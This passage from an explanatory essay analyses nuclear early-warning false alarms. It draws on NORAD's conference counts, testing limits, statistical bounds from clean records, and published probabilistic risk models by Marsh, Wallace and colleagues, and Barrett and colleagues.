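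Another commitment, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, deals more directly with how people use the machines. It calls on states to train personnel to understand what military AI can and cannot do, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. China was not among them. The declaration is voluntary, and each country decides how much training is enough.

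## Estimating how rare such alerts are

A warning crew's training and the number of separate links it needs to the sensors depend partly on how often consistent false alerts occur. Nobody has measured this directly, because the alerts are rare and governments keep most of the records secret. Engineers can test a system to see how it fails, and analysts can study the public record of past alerts. Both methods work least well for rare cases in which a single cause produces several matching false signals.

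### Testing for an attack that has never happened

Nobody can test a warning system on a real mass attack, but the system often handles smaller events. In the early 1980s, NORAD's officers assessed each foreign test launch as an unknown threat, even when intelligence staff had told them to expect it. Marsh explains that NORAD used these launches to test its system and added every detection to a permanent record. Such launches show that the sensors, links and crews can handle a few missiles, but give little information about how they would handle hundreds of missiles or false data that all agree.

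Military and security equipment, such as air cargo screeners, may perform well in testing but give so many false alarms in service that operators ignore it or turn it off, as Cazares discusses in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*. Base rates can explain much of the difference, because threats may be far more common in a test than in everyday service.

Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through new software to check whether it still detects known launches and now rejects a false alert that the old version accepted. But a replay tests only the equipment after the point where the recorder was connected, so a recording from the central computer cannot reveal a fault in the sensors. Recordings also cover only conditions that have already occurred. Before September 1983, Soviet engineers may have had no recording of the sun, high cloud and a warning satellite lining up over an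 American missile field.

The recordings contain no mass attack, but testers can simulate one. Simulated launches test whether the computers can handle the load and whether the software recognises the kind of raid its designers expect. If the designers forgot about sunlit clouds when they wrote both the detector and the simulator, running more simulations will not reveal the omission.

Engineers can look for shared errors more directly by inserting faults on purpose. They might corrupt a message, set a clock wrong or feed the same false track into the infrared and radar channels, then see how far the error spreads and which check stops it. However, they have to think of each fault first, and the number of combinations grows quickly. NORAD's 427M system had 84 computers. Even if each could fail in only one way, there would be 3,486 possible pairs of failures and 95,284 groups of three.

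It is even harder to estimate how often intermittent faults occur. According to a declassified talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, NORAD's engineers analysed recordings of the June 1980 alerts but could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. If a fault appears at random once in 1,000 hours on average, a 100-hour test has about a 10 per cent chance of catching it.

Exercises test the equipment and show whether officers know the procedures and how quickly they can follow them, but people who know they are in an exercise may not behave as they would in a war. Marsh allowed three minutes for sending and carrying out a launch order, which crews had done only in training. She thought six minutes was more realistic for a real attack, because of shock, confusion and denial.

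Exercises can also include only the false alerts that instructors think of, so a crew may reject all of them and still accept one with a cause the instructors never considered. Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and whether controllers' training struck the right balance between following a checklist and using judgement.

Reviewing real incidents is the best way to discover such a cause, because nobody has to imagine it beforehand. A review can also find faults that have not yet caused harm. After the alerts of June 1980, the Air Force checked more than 400 circuits containing over 3,000 wires and corrected errors in the wiring and the documentation. But investigators can review only incidents that someone noticed and recorded, and they may not find the exact cause, as with the test data of November 1979.

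### What the conference counts show

The most detailed public figures on missile warning are NORAD's counts of the conferences its officers held from 1977 to 1983, which Marsh published. A routine missile display conference dealt with an event that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with a sensor change that might produce unusual data. Duty officers held another kind of missile display conference to evaluate a possible threat to North America. The next level up, a threat assessment conference, included senior officers.

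| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years there were 17,796 routine conferences, 999 on possible threats and six threat assessment conferences. Nobody called a missile attack conference, the level that would have included the President.

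None of these columns counts near-launches. Officers held conferences to evaluate detections, so a large number of conferences mainly shows that the sensors were detecting a lot and that officers were checking the detections. The rise in conferences on possible threats, from 43 to 255 a year, could have an innocent explanation, such as better sensors.

Even the six threat assessment conferences varied in kind. The one in March 1980 followed real Soviet test launches. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the predicted danger area for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes. Marsh writes that the sensor site had no sign of a launch in any of the six cases, but this cannot be right for the March conference, or for the one in October 1979, when the Mount Hebo radar itself produced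 the false report.

The counts also leave out some serious false alerts. On 6 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines after a computer fault produced false data, but Hart and Goldwater's list of threat assessment conferences does not include that day. The list does include a conference prompted by a real Soviet exercise, so it is not an accurate record of false alerts.

The zeros after 1980 are hard to interpret too. Marsh wrote in March 1985 that no false alarms had occurred since 1980, but six months later GAO testified that false events had not stopped. The two statements are compatible if Marsh counted only alarms that led to a threat assessment conference. Procedures had also changed. Marsh explains that if a sensor site did not confirm a report, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault before calling such a conference. A false alert that would have been counted in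 1979 might therefore not have been counted in 1983.

### What the public record still lacks

Later releases have added detail about individual alerts but apparently no yearly counts after 1983. In 2012 the National Security Archive revealed the brief false alert of 28 May 1980, whose details were still classified then but have since become public. Its *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added records from the Carter presidential library, including Odom's account of the Mount Hebo alert, during which he wondered how to use the four or five minutes before the missile was expected to strike.

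The Defense Department has been slower to release its records than the State Department. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) complained that the Pentagon was still withholding information about the alerts on national security grounds after 31 years. Congress did not get all the information it wanted either. It had recommended quarterly reports on the modernisation of the warning system, but in 1985 GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them.

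Current false-alarm rates are not public, and neither are the thresholds and measures of effectiveness needed to interpret them. Secrecy about thresholds makes sense, because an enemy could design an attack to stay below them. Secrecy about decades-old counts of false alerts that officers resolved is harder to justify. Any newer counts might not be comparable with the old ones, because the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences instead of the levels used in 1980. No equivalent counts are public for the Soviet Union or Russia.

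### What a clean record can prove

When a failure has never occurred, the length of the clean record limits how frequent it could be. Let p be the probability of at least one failure in a year. If p stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of no failures in n years is

P(no failures in n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To find the 95 per cent confidence limit, set this equal to 0.05. For 40 years,

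p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

A system with no failures in 40 years could therefore still have a failure rate of about 7 per cent a year, or one failure in 14 years on average. A system with that rate would have a clean 40-year record about one time in 20, so the record is not enough to rule out that rate at the usual level of confidence. The true rate could still be far from 7 per cent.

Rarer failures take far longer to rule out. As a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of years without a failure gives the highest yearly rate that the record can't rule out. A system would need about 3,000 years without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000 a year. ShakeAlert had operated for about six years before it sent its first alert for a nonexistent earthquake. By the exact formula, which is more accurate for so short a record, six years without a failure rule out only rates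 above about 39 per cent a year.

Running several systems at once adds system-years faster, but only if the systems fail independently. Ten identical satellites operating for four years provide 40 system-years of evidence about random electronic faults. They provide much less evidence about an error they could all make together, such as misinterpreting the same sunlit cloud, because they are repeating one test under nearly the same conditions.

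Changing the software weakens the inference even for a single system. If engineers rewrote the software four years ago and nobody can show that the earlier record still applies, only four of the 40 years count. The limit then rises from 7 to 53 per cent a year. Some of the old record may still apply, for example to unchanged sensors, but engineers have to show that the new software uses them in the same way. NORAD's false alert of November 1979 came two months after the Air Force accepted the 427M system, so a good record with the previous computers would have been poor evidence about the new ones.

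A system's past false-alarm rate may also not hold when the threat changes. Hayes expects warning systems to face more nuclear-armed states and more launches of various kinds. A system that produced few false alarms when it watched mainly Soviet missile fields might produce many more when it has to interpret unfamiliar missiles from other countries. Having few false alarms in calm years is also little evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis, when commanders may change thresholds and alert levels.

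### Marsh's model of two false alarms at once

Analysts can improve their estimates by dividing the path to war into steps and estimating the probability of each, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers use it for nuclear power and spaceflight. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that it can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened by analysing the sequences of events that could lead to it.

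Marsh's thesis used a simple form of this method. Bereanu's earlier model had assumed that a false alarm would automatically trigger the American launch system, then the Soviet one. Marsh objected that people assess the data at each step and that a separate computer system controls launches. She divided the time between launch and impact into stages for detection, assessment and decision, then compared two policies for ordering a retaliatory strike.

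Under the policy she calls launch-on-warning, the President could retaliate after one type of sensor reported an attack and the sensor site confirmed the report. Launch-under-attack would require reports from both infrared and radar sensors. She treated the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and estimated a rate of one a year. If the President acted on every false alarm, launch-on-warning could therefore lead to accidental war in as little as one year on average. She called this a lower bound because an alarm would have to last long enough to convince him.

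For launch-under-attack, Marsh calculated how often two false alarms would overlap. An alarm of an intercontinental attack lasts at most about 30 minutes, the missile's flight time. She assumed that launching a counter-strike takes at least three minutes, so the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate λ, the probability that the next one starts within a time k is

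P = 1 − e^(−λk) ≈ λk

With one alarm a year, this is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.000051. The average wait for such a pair is about 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the second alarm would have to start within nine minutes, which gives a wait of about 58,400 years. Marsh thought the true waits would be longer, because she had counted any two alarms as a pair, even two from the same type of sensor.

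Marsh divided six alarms by six years, although her table covers seven. Correcting this lengthens the estimated average wait by about a third. The estimate depends far more on whether false alarms in infrared and radar are independent. If a common cause produced a false alarm in both once every 100 years, the average wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. Even a common cause that occurred only once in 1,000 years would reduce it to about 950.

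One of Marsh's six alarms shows that this problem is real. In November 1979, the simulated data that Smith described, which appeared to come from both satellites and radars, produced a double false alarm on NORAD's main display. Under Marsh's model, this should occur about once in 19,000 years. The alarm did not meet her full criteria for a launch, because the sensor sites had detected nothing and officers could check with them. Her long waiting time depends heavily on that check, which the formula does not include.

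### A false alarm during a crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) reached a much more alarming conclusion from NORAD's data. They found that under launch-on-warning, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. Their model concerns alarms that are still unresolved when leaders run out of time to decide.

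A rough calculation shows how ordinary conferences could produce such a high figure. NORAD held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, or about 21 every 30 days, which is how long the American nuclear alert lasted during the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose they take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve, and the times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. About 3 per cent would then last longer than 12 minutes. If leaders had 12 minutes to decide, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that at least one alarm in the 30 days would still be unresolved when that time ran out. With six minutes, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

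This calculation treats the conferences as independent and uses a peacetime rate. A crisis could make false alarms more frequent, or help officers resolve them faster because more staff are on duty. The result also depends on which conferences could lead to a launch. Marsh had criticised researchers, including Sennott and Crissey, for counting too many, and she also objected to their assumption that retaliation would be automatic if an alarm took too long to resolve.

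The 50 per cent figure is the probability of a dangerous alarm in a crisis, not the probability of war. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) point out in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur. Marsh's figure of 19,467 years is so different mainly because Marsh required two types of sensor to give a false alarm together, while Wallace and colleagues counted a single unresolved alarm.

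### A fault tree for calm and crisis

Barrett and colleagues combined both situations in a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back through the events needed to cause it. In their tree, a false alarm leads to war only if officers raise it to a missile attack conference and leaders then decide to launch. Either country can make this mistake, in a calm period or in a crisis. The tree also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that leaders mistake for an attack by the other country.

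Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual risk from inputs including Marsh's conference counts, decision times from Wallace and colleagues, and the history of crises. They gave the uncertain inputs probability distributions, and a computer repeatedly drew values from these to produce a range for the risk. In their "Danger Calm" case, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, while in "Safe Calm" they would believe one only during a crisis.

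One of the most important inputs is the chance that leaders would launch after a very serious false alarm. Barrett and colleagues considered the Norwegian rocket of 1995, when Russia did not launch, the only relevant case in calm times. They began by treating all probabilities as equally likely, then updated on that one case, which gave an average probability of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so the average there stayed at one half.

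The estimated risk depends heavily on the assumed chance that leaders would launch after such an alarm. In a shortened version of the calculation, one alarm in the 37 years the study covers, multiplied by a one-in-three chance of launching, gives a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year in calm times. If leaders would launch after only one in 1,000 such alarms, the risk falls to about 0.003 per cent. One alarm is not enough to show which figure is closer, and even that case is in doubt, because Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the 1995 alarm reached President Yeltsin. Removing it would raise the assumed chance of launching from a third to a half but leave no example of such an alarm.

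The estimate also depends on how it treats crises. In their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account of how NORAD judged an attack. NORAD gave equal weight to infrared sensors, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two justified high confidence. If intelligence already suggested an attack, one false sensor alarm could be enough to justify that confidence. In a crisis, NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. The protection from having two sensor types could therefore be lost when leaders were most ready to believe an alarm.

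Barrett and colleagues represent this by assuming launch-under-attack in calm times and launch-on-warning in a crisis. However, they treat the probability of a crisis as independent of the rest of the model, which leaves out a possible feedback. A false alarm that led one country to raise its readiness could help cause a crisis, which would make the next false alarm more dangerous.

Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018) puts the probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or just over 1 per cent a year at a constant rate. This estimate also covers crises that lead directly to nuclear war and conventional wars that escalate, so its similarity to the shortened calculation for false alarms does not confirm either figure.

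### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Critics can fairly object that these models turn guesses into precise-looking numbers. Marsh's thesis gives a figure of 19,467 years, but this can fall to 100 if one unmeasured common cause exists. Barrett and colleagues call some of their own inputs on nuclear terrorism "somewhat arbitrary". They also acknowledge that a full analysis would need much more information than is public, and that complex systems may interact in ways nobody can predict. A government that cited a low estimate as proof of safety, or an activist who cited a high one as proof of imminent disaster, would be misusing the estimate.

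Defenders reply that analysts can use a model to compare safeguards without knowing the total risk. In Marsh's model, if a common cause occurs once every 100 years, halving its rate lengthens the average wait for a double alarm by about 100 years, while halving the rate of ordinary false alarms lengthens it by less than six months. Reducing the common cause remains the better choice unless it occurs less than once in about 13,000 years, so an engineer who has no idea whether it occurs every 50 years or every 5,000 can still decide which problem to work on first.

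This is a good reply when the same safeguard works best across all the plausible inputs. RAND used fault trees for a similar purpose, to help both countries find ways to reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues' tree likewise highlights the rule for crises. If one sensor and an intelligence assessment can together justify high confidence, better radars may help less than requiring both sensor types at all times. However, that requirement leaves less time to decide and could delay the response to a real attack.

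The reply is weaker when the ranking changes with the guesses. Whether to spend money on safeguards for calm periods or for crises depends on how often crises occur and how leaders behave in them, and the models rest on little evidence about either. Hellman supports the method but warns that it is much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence than to engineering. A study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory treats the method as one of four complementary approaches, along with historical case studies, expert judgement and the theory of complex systems.

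Analysts also cannot rank safeguards against causes they have left out of their models. Marsh excluded sabotage and human errors that disrupt communications, so her model cannot estimate the value of protection against them. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan criticised defence officials for blaming false warnings on cheap chips and wrong tapes when the command system had deeper design problems. A fault tree built from the official explanations would repeat that mistake. Fuller records of past false alerts, including those that officers dismissed within seconds, would help analysts find the missing causes.
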